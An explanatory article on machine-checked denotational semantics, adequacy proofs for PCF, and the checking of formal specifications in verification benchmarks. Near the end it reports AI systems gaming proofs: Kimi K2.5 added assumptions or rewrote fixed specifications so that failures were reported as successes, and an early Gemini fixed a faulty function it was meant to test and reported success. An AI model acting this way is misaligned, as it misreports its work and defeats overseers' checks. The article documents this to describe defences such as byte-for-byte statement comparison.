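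The fixed-point constant of PCF denotes fix, and this allows tests of recursive programs. One of them counts down to zero and then returns 42:

```
g(a) = 42 if a = 0, otherwise g(a − 1)
```

For the argument 5, Agda unfolds fix with apply-fix, finds that 5 is not 0, and is left with the same function applied to 4. After six unfoldings it reaches ↑42 and accepts refl. Rewriting with apply-fix could go on forever, but Agda evaluates an expression only until its outermost constructor is visible, so it unfolds fix again only when a comparison requires it. A second recursive test adds 4 to 38.

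These are tests in the programmer's sense, so a correct countdown from 5 doesn't prove that the countdown from 6 is correct. They also exercise the postulates, since removing any one of the rewrite rules for these properties would break at least one test for the λ-calculus or PCF.

The third example, Scm, is a sublanguage of Scheme with constants, identifiers, procedure calls, procedure definitions, conditionals and assignments. Its semantics uses continuations. The denotation of an expression takes a function representing the rest of the program and passes the expression's value to it. The domain equations are recursive because values include procedures, which take values as arguments. Mosses and colleagues postulate the domain E of values and declare separately that truth values, numbers, pairs, procedures and some special constants belong to it.

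The function that stores a list in memory calls itself on shorter and shorter sequences. Agda's termination check cannot confirm that they get shorter because the type of sequences is a postulate, so the Agda version uses fix instead. Scm has no tests so far. Its published definition leaves some operations unspecified, such as the choice of a free memory location, and a calculation that reached one would get stuck.

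### Mistakes in published definitions

The full semantics in the Scheme standard is much larger than Scm. Mosses (2025), in *Checking a Denotational Semantics of Scheme in Agda*, embedded the version from the fifth revised report of 1998. One error is in the definition of call-with-values, a procedure that passes the results of one procedure to another as arguments:

```
cwv = twoarg (λε₁ ε₂ κ. applicate ε₁ ⟨⟩ (λε*. applicate ε₂ ε*))
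```

The function applicate takes a procedure, a sequence of arguments and a continuation. Its second use omits the continuation, so the rest of the program, κ, never receives a result. The last part should be `applicate ε₂ ε* κ`. Anton van Straaten noticed this in 2002 while implementing the semantics in Scheme, yet the seventh report repeats the mistake. In 1986 the editors generated the printed equations by machine from an executable version. Later editors changed the equations without going back to that version, and call-with-values first appeared in the 1998 report.

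Another finding concerns the 1998 equation for procedure calls. Scheme doesn't fix the order in which a call evaluates its parts, so the equation shuffles the expressions in the call and then takes the denotation of the shuffled list. That list is a new piece of syntax, not a part of the call, so the equation isn't compositional. Agda's termination check rejected it for the related reason that the recursion doesn't visibly go down to smaller phrases. Mosses suggests taking the denotations of the expressions first and shuffling those.

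Agda also missed mistakes. The report uses plain sets such as {false, true} where the notation requires domains, and Agda accepted them because that version of the embedding treated every type as a domain. Passing the termination check also doesn't prove that a semantics is compositional. Agda allows a recursive call on a part of a part, but a compositional equation may use only the denotations of the immediate parts.

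An older example comes from object-oriented programming, where a class inherits methods from its parent class. In 1989, William Cook and Jens Palsberg published two semantics of inheritance, one that looks up methods step by step and one that is denotational, and proved that they agree. Mosses (2024), in *Towards Verification of a Denotational Semantics of Inheritance*, wrote both in Agda. When an expression calls method m of e₁, the value of e₁ may be an object or a number, but the 1989 equation looks up m in it either way. Agda required a separate case for numbers, and Mosses made the result ⊥. The 1989 definition also used the name of a primitive operation as if it were a function, a mistake Cook and Palsberg had corrected in their 1994 journal version.

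Mosses calls the issues minor. After he fixed them, Agda accepted the proofs of all four lemmas. He had not yet checked the remaining three propositions or the main theorem when he published.

### Well-formed definitions that are wrong

If Agda accepts a definition, every operation in it receives arguments of the right types, its equations cover every form of syntax, and every recursion either visibly terminates or goes through fix. The definition can still describe the wrong language. For example, Agda would accept ⟦C⟧(s) = s as a definition of IMP, even though it makes every command leave the state unchanged.

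Two errors in another of Mosses's definitions show that this is a practical problem. *A Compositional Semantics for eval in Scheme* (Mosses 2025) extends Scm with quoted data and with eval, which converts data into an expression and runs it. Olivier Danvy read a draft and pointed out that the conversion differed significantly from what Scheme implementations do. An anonymous reviewer noticed that the denotations of quoted data violated an equivalence required by the Scheme standard. Both found the errors by comparing the definition with Scheme. Agda could help only afterwards. Mosses corrected the second error and stated the equivalence as a theorem, and Agda checked its proof.

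### Whether such domains exist

Well-formedness also depends on the postulates, and an earlier set of postulates was contradictory. In the version that Mosses used for the Scheme report, Domain was another name for Set, so every type was a domain. The postulate that every domain has an element ⊥ therefore gave the empty type an element, from which any statement can be proved. The postulate for fix led to the same contradiction, because applying fix to the identity function on the empty type returns an element of that type.

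Mosses knew this and argued that it did not matter as long as he used Agda to check types. His experience supports this argument, since every type error that Agda reported during the work on eval was a genuine mistake. The argument does not extend to proofs, because the contradiction would have let anyone prove any lemma about Scheme. The 2026 version fixes this by making Domain a type of its own. Now only carriers have to contain ⊥, and no postulate makes the empty type a carrier. Agda also rejects domain constructors applied to ordinary types, such as the plain sets in the Scheme report.

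A conflict with classical logic remains. Let N be the flat domain of natural numbers, and assume that ↑0 differs from ⊥. As in synthetic domain theory, the trouble comes from a function that classical logic lets us define by cases:

```
h(x) = ↑0   if x = ⊥
       ⊥    otherwise
```

In standard domain theory, h is not continuous because it does not preserve the order. We have ⊥ ⊑ ↑0, but h(⊥) = ↑0 does not lie below h(↑0) = ⊥. A program that computed h would have to return 0 exactly when another computation runs forever. But dom-cts makes h an element of ⟪ N →ᶜ N ⟫, so p = fix h exists, and p = h(p) by apply-fix. If p is ⊥, this equation gives ⊥ = ↑0, and if p is anything else, it gives p = ⊥. Both cases are impossible if ↑0 differs from ⊥, so the postulates then contradict classical logic.

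The contradiction disappears if ↑0 equals ⊥. The postulates quoted above allow this, and all of them could hold if every carrier had exactly one element. A reviewer of the paper raised the one-element possibility for D∞. The rewrite rule makes ⟪ D∞ ⟫ as large as the type of all functions from ⟪ D∞ ⟫ to itself, and in classical set theory only a set with one element has this property. All elements of ⟪ D∞ ⟫ would then be equal, so the equations in the λ-calculus tests would be true even if the semantics were wrong.

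Mosses and colleagues reply that a proof by refl cannot use such an argument about size. Agda computes both sides and compares the resulting expressions, so it would reject refl as a proof that the countdown returns ↑41, even if ↑41 and ↑42 were the same element. This answers the worry that the tests pass for the wrong reason, but it does not settle whether there are carriers in which ↑41 and ↑42 differ and all the postulates hold.

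Mosses and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the postulates are consistent with a higher-order intuitionistic logic, such as the one Simpson uses for synthetic domain theory. That logic does not allow the case split in the definition of h. They hope to derive the domains and their operations in Agda from a few axioms like Simpson's, and expect that the definitions of the λ-calculus, PCF and Scm could then stay unchanged.

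## Proving that the mathematical meaning agrees with execution

The equation ⟦t⟧ = 42 assigns a number to the program t, but it doesn't establish what happens when t runs. A well-typed definition of ⟦·⟧ could assign 42 to a program that never stops. To rule this out, we need an operational semantics for the same language and a proof that it agrees with the mathematical meaning. The classic case is the functional language PCF. De Jong traces the theorem, known as adequacy, to Gordon Plotkin's 1977 work.

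### Soundness, adequacy and full abstraction

Lennon-Bertrand defines the execution of PCF by a relation t ⇓ v, which means that the term t evaluates to the value v. Values are the numerals, true, false, and functions of the form fun x. t. These are the main rules:

```
v ⇓ v                      for every value v
succ(t) ⇓ succ(v)          if t ⇓ v
if b then t else u ⇓ v     if b ⇓ true and t ⇓ v, or b ⇓ false and u ⇓ v
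f u ⇓ v                    if f ⇓ fun x. t and t[u/x] ⇓ v
fix(f) ⇓ v                 if f (fix(f)) ⇓ v
```

Here t[u/x] is t with u in place of x. The argument u enters the function body unevaluated, so a function that ignores its argument returns a result even if the argument would run forever. One such argument is Ω = fix(fun x. x). Any derivation of Ω ⇓ v would contain a shorter derivation of Ω ⇓ v, so no derivation exists.

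As before, nat and bool denote flat domains, ⟦f u⟧ is ⟦f⟧(⟦u⟧), and ⟦fix(f)⟧ is the least fixed point of ⟦f⟧. Three statements describe how well the two definitions fit together:

```
Soundness          if t ⇓ v, then ⟦t⟧ = ⟦v⟧
Adequacy           if ⟦t⟧ = ⟦v⟧ and t has type nat or bool, then t ⇓ v
Full abstraction   ⟦t⟧ = ⟦u⟧ exactly when t ≅ u
```

The relation ≅ is contextual equivalence. A context C is a program with a hole, and C[t] is C with t in the hole. t ≅ u means that C[t] ⇓ v exactly when C[u] ⇓ v, for every value v and every context C that yields a complete program of type nat or bool.

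The meaning of "adequacy" varies, so it helps to check what a given theorem by that name covers. *Domain-Theoretic Foundations of Functional Programming*, for example, uses the word for soundness and adequacy together. Soundness of a semantics is also unrelated to soundness bugs in a proof checker.

Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, because a semantics that maps every term to the same object is sound. Such a semantics isn't adequate, since it gives 0 and 1 the same denotation although 0 does not evaluate to 1. If a semantics is both sound and adequate, a program of type nat denotes ⊥ exactly when it runs forever.

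Adequacy would be false at function types. The terms fun x. (fun y. y) 0 and fun x. 0 denote the same function, but both are values, so neither evaluates to the other.

The proof of soundness is an induction over the rules of evaluation. For fix, suppose f (fix(f)) ⇓ v and the two sides have equal denotations. Then

```
⟦fix(f)⟧ = ⟦f⟧(⟦fix(f)⟧)     ⟦fix(f)⟧ is a fixed point of ⟦f⟧
         = ⟦f (fix(f))⟧      meaning of application
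         = ⟦v⟧               induction hypothesis
```

This calculation would work for any fixed point. It would still work if we declared that Ω denotes 7, because the identity function maps 7 to 7. Only the proof of adequacy uses the fact that the fixed point is the least one.

### Why induction on terms gets stuck

Adequacy can't be proved just by assuming it for the parts of a term and deriving it for the whole. This works for succ(t), because t also has type nat, but it fails for an application f u of type nat. Suppose ⟦f⟧(⟦u⟧) = 5. We have to show that f u evaluates to 5, but f has a function type, and adequacy gives no information about terms of function type.

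Suppose we add to the induction hypothesis that f evaluates to some function fun x. t. We still need to show that t[u/x] ⇓ 5. The induction hypothesis doesn't apply to t[u/x], because that term isn't a part of f u. It can even be much larger than f u, since x may occur many times in t. De Jong's thesis, *Domain Theory in Constructive and Predicative Univalent Foundations* (2023), also proves adequacy indirectly because, unlike soundness, it has no straightforward proof by induction.

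### A relation between denotations and terms

The detour is to prove a stronger statement that covers function types too. Lennon-Bertrand, following a method of Plotkin and Ketan Mulmuley, defines a relation d ◁ t between an element d of a domain and a closed term t, meaning a term without free variables. Its definition is by recursion on the type of t:

```
at nat      d ◁ t   if d = n implies t ⇓ n, for every number n
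at bool     d ◁ t   if d = b implies t ⇓ b, for b = true and b = false
at σ → τ    d ◁ t   if e ◁ u implies d(e) ◁ t u, for all e and u of type σ
```

A relation of this kind, in which related functions take related arguments to related results, is called a logical relation. The main theorem is that ⟦t⟧ ◁ t for every closed term t. Adequacy follows because if ⟦t⟧ = 5, then 5 ◁ t, so t ⇓ 5 by the first line of the definition.

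Induction on terms can now prove the main theorem. For an application, the hypotheses are ⟦f⟧ ◁ f and ⟦u⟧ ◁ u, and the definition at function types gives ⟦f⟧(⟦u⟧) ◁ f u. The remaining cases need three facts, each with its own proof by induction on types:

```
Bottom    ⊥ ◁ t for every t
Limits    if dₙ ◁ t for every member dₙ of a chain, then the limit is related to t
Values    if d ◁ t, and t′ evaluates to every value that t evaluates to, then d ◁ t′
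```

The fact about ⊥ holds at nat because ⊥ is not a number, so the definition imposes no condition. The fact about limits also holds at nat because a chain in a flat domain reaches its limit after finitely many members.

The body t of a function fun x. t has a free variable, so the induction must also cover open terms. For these, we prove that if we replace each variable with a closed term, and use an element related to that term as the variable's meaning, the resulting meaning and term are related. For fun x. t and any e ◁ u, the induction hypothesis then relates the meaning of t at x = e to t[u/x]. By the rule for application, (fun x. t) u evaluates to every value that t[u/x] evaluates to, and the fact about values completes the case.

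For fix(f), write g for ⟦f⟧ and assume g ◁ f. The denotation of fix(f) is the limit of ⊥, g(⊥), g(g(⊥)) and so on. We show that each of these is related to fix(f):

```
⊥ ◁ fix(f)                                 fact about bottom
if d ◁ fix(f), then g(d) ◁ f (fix(f))      because g ◁ f
               and  g(d) ◁ fix(f)          fact about values, rule for fix
```

So every approximation is related to fix(f), and by the fact about limits, so is their limit. The argument works only for the least fixed point because it starts from ⊥. It also explains the factorial table. If fact is a PCF program for the factorial, then its approximation f₄ satisfies f₄ ◁ fact. Since f₄(3) = 6, the program fact 3 must evaluate to 6.

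### From equal denotations to a safe replacement

Contextual equivalence is what a compiler writer wants to know before replacing t by u, but a direct proof has to consider every possible context. Denotations make this unnecessary. Suppose ⟦t⟧ = ⟦u⟧, and let C be any context of the right type. Then

```
C[t] ⇓ v   implies   ⟦C[t]⟧ = ⟦v⟧    soundness
           implies   ⟦C[u]⟧ = ⟦v⟧    compositionality
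           implies   C[u] ⇓ v        adequacy
```

The same steps with t and u exchanged give the other direction, so t ≅ u. In particular, C[t] runs forever exactly when C[u] does.

Inlining is an optimisation that replaces a function call by the function's body, with the argument filled in. In PCF it turns (fun x. t) u into t[u/x]. The two have equal denotations:

```
⟦(fun x. t) u⟧ = ⟦fun x. t⟧(⟦u⟧)
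               = the meaning of t when x has the value ⟦u⟧
               = ⟦t[u/x]⟧
```

The last step is a substitution lemma, proved by a routine induction on t. Inlining is therefore safe in every PCF program. A compiler usually inlines inside a larger program, where t and u can contain further variables, and Lennon-Bertrand notes that the theorem extends to such open terms.

The result depends on how the language treats arguments. Many languages are call-by-value, which means they evaluate an argument before running the function body. In such a language, (fun x. 0) Ω runs forever because Ω does, but inlining would turn it into 0. In Benton and colleagues' semantics for a call-by-value version of PCF, the corresponding programs have different denotations, ⊥ and 0, so an attempt to prove this case of inlining correct would fail.

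### Parallel-or

Full abstraction asks for the converse as well, that contextually equivalent terms always have equal denotations. The Scott model, which is the interpretation of PCF in domains and continuous functions, does not have this property. The standard counterexample uses a function called parallel-or:

| por | true | false | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **false** | true | false | ⊥ |
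| **⊥** | true | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Parallel or (por) returns true as soon as one argument is true, even if the other never finishes. A machine could compute it by alternating between the two arguments, but PCF evaluates one thing at a time. The usual definition, "if x then true else y", never finishes if x runs forever, even when y is true. Plotkin proved that no closed PCF term denotes por, although the model contains it because it is continuous.

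For b = true and b = false, let

```
T_b = fun f. if f true Ω
             then (if f Ω true
                   then (if f false false then Ω else b)
                   else Ω)
             else Ω
```

The function T_b tests whether f behaves like parallel-or and returns b if it does. ⟦T_true⟧ maps por to true and ⟦T_false⟧ maps it to false, so the two terms have different denotations.

No PCF term f can pass all three tests, because its denotation p would then have to be por. For example, p is continuous and so preserves the order, which means p(false, ⊥) lies below p(false, false), which is false. p(false, ⊥) also lies below p(false, true), which is true because it lies above p(⊥, true). Only ⊥ lies below both false and true, so p(false, ⊥) is ⊥. The other entries of the table follow similarly.

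So T_true f and T_false f both run forever for every PCF term f. Lennon-Bertrand uses the logical relation to prove that two functions are contextually equivalent if they behave alike on every PCF argument. T_true and T_false are therefore contextually equivalent, although their denotations differ.

Failing to prove ⟦t⟧ = ⟦u⟧ doesn't show that replacing t with u is wrong, which would require a context in which they behave differently. A successful proof is still reliable, because the step from equal denotations to contextual equivalence needs only soundness, compositionality and adequacy. How often contextually equivalent programs have different denotations depends on their types. According to *Domain-Theoretic Foundations of Functional Programming*, the Scott model is fully abstract for functions that take only numbers and return a number. Full abstraction first fails for functions that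 take such functions as arguments, such as T_b.

One repair is to add por to the language, which makes the same model fully abstract. An advantage of the stricter notion of equality is that any equation proved in the Scott model still justifies replacing one term with the other after this addition, whereas T_true ≅ T_false becomes false.

The other repair is to remove por from the model. Gérard Berry did this by restricting the model to a narrower class of functions, but it still contains other functions that PCF cannot define. In the 1990s, two groups (Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria; Hyland and Ong) found fully abstract models that treat execution as a game between a program and its environment.

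No model can make contextual equivalence in PCF decidable, even for a small fragment of the language. Ralph Loader studied a fragment with truth values and functions but without numbers or recursion, apart from a built-in nonterminating term Ω. Every type in this fragment denotes a finite domain, so a computer can compute the denotations of two programs in the Scott model and compare them. Loader proved that contextual equivalence in the fragment is still undecidable. Any automatic check that accepts only true equivalences must therefore miss some of them.

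### Machine-checked proofs of adequacy

Benton and colleagues checked soundness and adequacy for their call-by-value PCF in Coq, and wrote in 2010 that nobody seemed to have mechanised these results for a higher-order language before. Unlike the adequacy theorem above, theirs covers every type, but it states only that a closed expression evaluates to some value if its denotation is not ⊥. If the expression denotes a number, soundness then identifies the value. For example, if ⟦e⟧ = 5 and e ⇓ v, then ⟦v⟧ = 5, so v is the numeral 5.

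They also proved both theorems for an untyped language, where a logical relation cannot be defined by recursion on types. They instead obtained the relation from the minimality property of their solution to the domain equation. Their development is constructive, and where constructing limits needs a principle of choice, they use a form that is provable in Coq.

De Jong also used Coq, with the UniMath library, to check both theorems for his constructive version of the Scott model, in which L(ℕ) replaces the flat domain of numbers. His version of PCF has two constants instead of functions with variables, so the induction doesn't have to cover open terms. The logical relation in *Domain Theory in Constructive and Predicative Univalent Foundations* follows the same pattern as ◁, and the case of fix uses lemmas about ⊥ and limits.

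The proof assumes function extensionality, propositional extensionality and propositional truncation. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Propositional truncation turns any type into a statement that the type has an element, without recording which one. De Jong assumes neither excluded middle nor countable choice.

A more recent proof covers FPC, a call-by-value language with recursive types. Siek, Heimerdinger and colleagues (2026), in *Denotational Results in Compiler Correctness and Comparisons with Operational Approaches*, used Agda to check adequacy for two models, one based on Scott domains and the other a graph model. In the graph model, a program denotes a set of finite pieces of evidence about its behavior, such as single input-output pairs of a function. They proved the graph model adequate for three operational definitions (an interpreter,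 an abstract machine and reduction rules) and the Scott domains adequate for the interpreter. The code passes Agda's safe mode without postulates, and the part on Scott domains takes de Jong's three principles as explicit hypotheses.

Recursive types make logical relations harder to define, because unfolding a recursive type can produce a larger one. In their proofs about compilation, Siek and colleagues therefore use recursion on the depth of the finite elements in the graph model, and on the stages of the domain's construction in the Scott model.

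The PCF definition that Mosses and colleagues checked in Agda uses postulated domains. Adequacy does not follow from the postulates because they allow carriers with only one element. In that case Ω and 0 have the same denotation, even though only 0 evaluates to 0.

### What equal denotations leave out

The following two functions differ only in the last part of their definitions:

```
fast(x) = if x = 0 then true else fast(x − 1)
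slow(x) = if x = 0 then true else (if slow(x − 1) then slow(x − 1) else false)
```

For any b, whether true, false or ⊥, "if b then b else false" equals b. The two definitions therefore describe the same continuous function F, and fast and slow both denote its least fixed point, which returns true for every natural number. But slow calls itself twice where fast calls itself once. On input n, fast makes n + 1 calls in total and slow makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 30, fast makes 31 calls and slow makes 2,147,483,647.

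Contextual equivalence doesn't distinguish them either, since a context can observe only the final value. The same is true of programs that differ only in memory use. For example, the recursive factorial has to store x unfinished multiplications, while a version that passes the product along as a second argument stores none.

Running time can also reveal secrets. A program that compares a typed password with the stored one can either stop at the first wrong character or always read to the end. Both versions return the same true-or-false answer for every input, so they denote the same function. But an attacker who times the version that stops early can learn how many leading characters were right, and so guess the password one character at a time.

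Two commands with the same denotation can give different results when other threads are running. In IMP, "X := X + 2" and "X := X + 1; X := X + 1" denote the same function on states. Suppose X starts at 0 and another thread runs Y := X. If that thread runs between the two assignments, Y ends up as 1, which can't happen with the single assignment. IMP's semantics has no operation for running commands in parallel, so compositionality does not guarantee that the two commands are interchangeable in this context.

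A model can include any of these features if its denotations record them. If a denotation is a result together with a number of steps, fast and slow have different meanings. Inlining also changes the meaning, because it saves a step, so one has to prove instead that the new program gives the same result in no more steps. For threads, a denotation can be a set of traces that show where other threads may change the state. Martín Abadi and Gordon Plotkin gave such a semantics for threads that run until they yield control, and Benton and colleagues formalised full abstraction results for it in Coq.

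## Checking that the theorem says what was intended

Adequacy lets us draw conclusions about a program's runs from a theorem about its denotation. But a proof assistant cannot check whether the theorem says what its author intended, so a checked proof can guarantee much less than its author believes.

### Three theorems that guarantee too little

Suppose someone wants a verified sorting function and proves this:

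```
for every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order
```

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If it didn't require matching counts, a function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would pass. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *CLEVER* that some automatically generated specifications in an earlier benchmark are similarly weak and accept a program that always returns zero.

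For a compressor, the obvious theorem is that no data gets lost:

```
for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x
```

The property decompress(compress(x)) = x holds even if both functions return their input unchanged. No program could satisfy the specification if it also required compress(x) to be shorter than x for every x. There are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two files would share a compressed form and decompress could not recover both. A better specification names a file format and requires that a separately defined decoder for that format recover x from compress(x). How much space the compressor saves still has to be measured.

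The third theorem is about a function that searches a list for a number k:

```
if xs is strictly increasing and k occurs in xs more than once,
then find(xs, k) is the leftmost position of k
```

No strictly increasing list contains a number twice, so no input meets the precondition and the theorem is vacuous. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof needs no facts about find, and the theorem also holds for a function that always returns 7. The theorem's author probably meant "ascending", which allows equal neighbours.

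A specification is too weak if it accepts incorrect programs and too strong if it rejects correct ones. A stricter precondition makes the theorem weaker, because the theorem then covers fewer inputs. Papers often use the terms "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they disagree about which is which for preconditions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a precondition sound if it admits every valid input, while *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it admits no invalid input.

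### How to review a specification

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate faulty specifications with a search function that should return the leftmost position of k in an ascending list, counting from 0, or −1 if k does not occur. Here is a draft with a mistake in it:

```
Pre(xs)          xs is in ascending order
Post(xs, k, p)   (p = −1 and k does not occur in xs) or xs[p] = k
```

**Checking a theorem's statement requires reading every definition it uses**, including those from the library. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, and `xs[p]!` returns a default value if p is past the end of the list. For natural numbers the default is 0, so a Lean version of Post that used `xs[p]!` would accept position 100 in a list of five elements when k = 0.

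Reading can catch any kind of error, but readers overlook a lot. CLEVER's annotators spent about 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's, but a later audit found faults in half of them. Language models are not reliable readers either. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that failed a concrete test.

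**Proving that some input meets the precondition** rules out a vacuous theorem. For the draft, the list [10, 20] is enough. The example should be a typical input, because the empty list would meet even a precondition that admits nothing else. If some valid input has no output that satisfies the postcondition, no program can meet the specification, so it is also worth proving that every valid input has one.

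*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a benchmark of 43 multi-file Lean projects. Each specification takes the implementation as a parameter, so an AI agent that suspects a contradiction can prove that no implementation satisfies the specification. Agents can also prove that the reference code is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

One check is to prove that the specification accepts known examples and rejects known counterexamples. In the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1. The draft of Post correctly accepts p = 1 but also accepts p = 3, which reveals its mistake. Counterexamples are easy to neglect. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs largely from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants submit inputs designed to break each other's programs. When they tested only cases that a specification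 should accept, 76.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed. When they added cases that it should reject, the share fell to 57.8%. Even a large set of cases leaves some inputs untested.

**One test is to alter the program and check whether the proof still works.** Suppose `find` scans the list from the left, and we change it to scan from the right. The draft theorem is still provable, so it does not express "leftmost". If the proof had failed, that would be weaker evidence that the theorem does express it, because proof scripts also fail after harmless changes. It is safer to prove that the altered program violates the specification on a particular input.

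Past bugs provide realistic alterations. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents cases from open-source projects where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from its fix but the project's test suite does not. An alteration can also reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. According to *P³* (2026), AI agents sometimes meet VERINA's specifications with exponential-time programs, because the specifications do not limit running time. This step cannot show that a specification is too strong.

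**One check is to prove that the specification accepts the same outputs as a second, independent one.** In an ascending list, the leftmost position of k equals the number of elements smaller than k, so the second specification can require the result to be this number if k occurs and −1 otherwise. The proof fails for the draft but succeeds once Post also requires that k does not occur before position p. If the customer counts positions from 1, both specifications are wrong in the same way and the proof still succeeds.

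### Benchmarks that test specifications

CLEVER uses this last step to score models. For each of 161 small programming tasks, a model reads an English description, writes a Lean specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

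*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 tasks by the original criterion. The agents also found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80, the trouble lay in how the author had expressed the requirement in Lean. Fifteen used "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, "n ≥ 0 and the output has length n" is impossible to satisfy for n = −1, whereas "if n ≥ 0, then the output has length n" leaves that case open. Twelve lacked parentheses. Lean reads A ∧ B → C as (A ∧ B) → C, so consider this condition, meant to hold for every i:

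```
length(out) = length(in) ∧ i < length(in) → out[i] = 2 · in[i]
```

An output of the wrong length makes the left side of the implication false, so the condition holds whatever the output contains. The intended condition was A ∧ (B → C).

A successful proof did not reveal such errors. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed references. They were given the specification and could write a program to fit it, even where it contradicted the English description. Comparing specifications exposed more of the errors than proving programs did.

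The equivalence theorem has a gap of its own. It has this form, where P and Q are the two specifications:

```
for every program f:  (P(f, x) for every x)  ⇔  (Q(f, x) for every x)
```

A theorem that a program f satisfies P on every input if and only if it satisfies Q on every input can hold vacuously. If no program can satisfy P on some input, and none can satisfy Q on some input, both sides are false for every f, and the theorem holds however much P and Q differ on other inputs. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing P(f, x) and Q(f, x) separately for each input x.

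Requiring equivalence to a reference can also rule out reasonable specifications. One task requires dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether a single-digit month is allowed. For 13 tasks with sound references, the agents' specifications were defensible readings of the description but never matched the reference. If one accepts every specification that the agents judged valid, Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. That figure depends on the agents' own judgment, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) excludes CLEVER and several other Lean collections from its evaluation because of their specifications.

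Agarwal and colleagues run each candidate specification on test cases instead of using reference specifications. Their 581 tasks use Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks, two other commercial models for 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models for about a quarter or less. Models that could solve a problem did not always specify it correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly.

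Proofs have become much easier to obtain. In 2025, the best general-purpose model in VERINA's evaluation proved 4.9% of the 189 tasks in one attempt and wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3%. When given the specification, agents in the *P³* experiments produced accepted programs and proofs for up to 74.6% of the same tasks. Larger projects remain harder, and the best agent on Vero completed 27 of 43.

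VeriContest is a benchmark of about a thousand contest problems in Rust. The VeriContest paper reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48.31% of the problems and a Verus proof for 13.95%, each on the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had Lean proofs for every problem, 1,325 theorems in all, written by Claude Opus 5.5 at a median cost of $1.20. Claude could revise each proof after an error message, so the two proof rates are not directly comparable.

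The benchmark supplied expert-reviewed specifications, so Claude did not have to work out what the programs should do. The specifications still had to be restated for Lean, and Serbanuta and colleagues checked the restated versions with the methods above. Test cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007. Most of the others had no tests or had tests that could not run to completion. For these, an AI agent compared restated specifications with the originals, checking 169 individually and a sample of another 178. It found none that was wrong or weakened. The team works for Asymptotic, a verification company, and says it does not yet know how well the results carry over to projects whose specifications must be written from scratch.

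### When the prover changes the statement

A good specification helps only if the finished proof is about that specification. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote the specification, which was meant to stay unchanged. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. An extra assumption such as "xs is empty" can make a theorem about lists trivial, and Lean accepts the proof because it is a correct proof of the new statement. Sosso and colleagues then had their software compare the fixed parts of the file with the original and restore them.

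An AI model can also change the program it was asked to check. *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* is the warning behind the essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, which recounts a test of an early version of Gemini. The model was given a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a test that would try it on many inputs. It corrected the function, tested the corrected version and reported success.

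Comparing text prevents the simplest substitutions. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem statement and the generated code around it are identical, byte for byte, to what their translator produced. Vero's grader inserts the agent's answers into a fresh copy of the project. A new definition can still change what a symbol such as ≤ means without changing the theorem's text, so the grader also screens the agent's declarations, partly with a language model. These checks don't help if the theorem statement was wrong from the start.

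### Monad: a proof before the code

Writing a specification can also expose errors in a design. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, began one proof when it had only a design document. Monad decides which transactions to include before executing the most recent blocks, so it has only an older balance for each account. The sender may since have spent the money needed for the transaction fee. The design therefore reserves up to 10 MON, the blockchain's currency, in each account for fees. The central theorem, fee solvency, is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay the fee when the transaction's turn comes. At the time, a violation would have halted the chain.

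The proof in Rocq took four person-weeks in July 2025. While working on it, the team noticed that the design checked only the sender's balance after a transaction. A transaction sent by Bob can trigger code that empties Alice's account, and Alice then cannot pay for her next transaction, which has already been accepted. The corrected design checks every changed account that is not a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain). In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the original document and missed this error, though it found another.

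The theorem was about a model of the checks, and the C++ code was written later. That code had a bug that crashed a node on the test network. Monad executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then repeats any whose assumptions turn out to be wrong. The new check relied on a provisional balance without recording that it had. The model had no provisional balances, so the proof could not reveal the bug. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, and believes that doing such a proof earlier would have caught the bug.

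Claude Opus 4.8 did not find the bug when given the C++ code and the design document. When given the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. The team then asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, and it found the bug. The company ran only a handful of these trials itself, and they led it to a low-effort routine: write the theorem, ask a model for counterexamples, repair the design, and attempt a proof only when the model finds no more.

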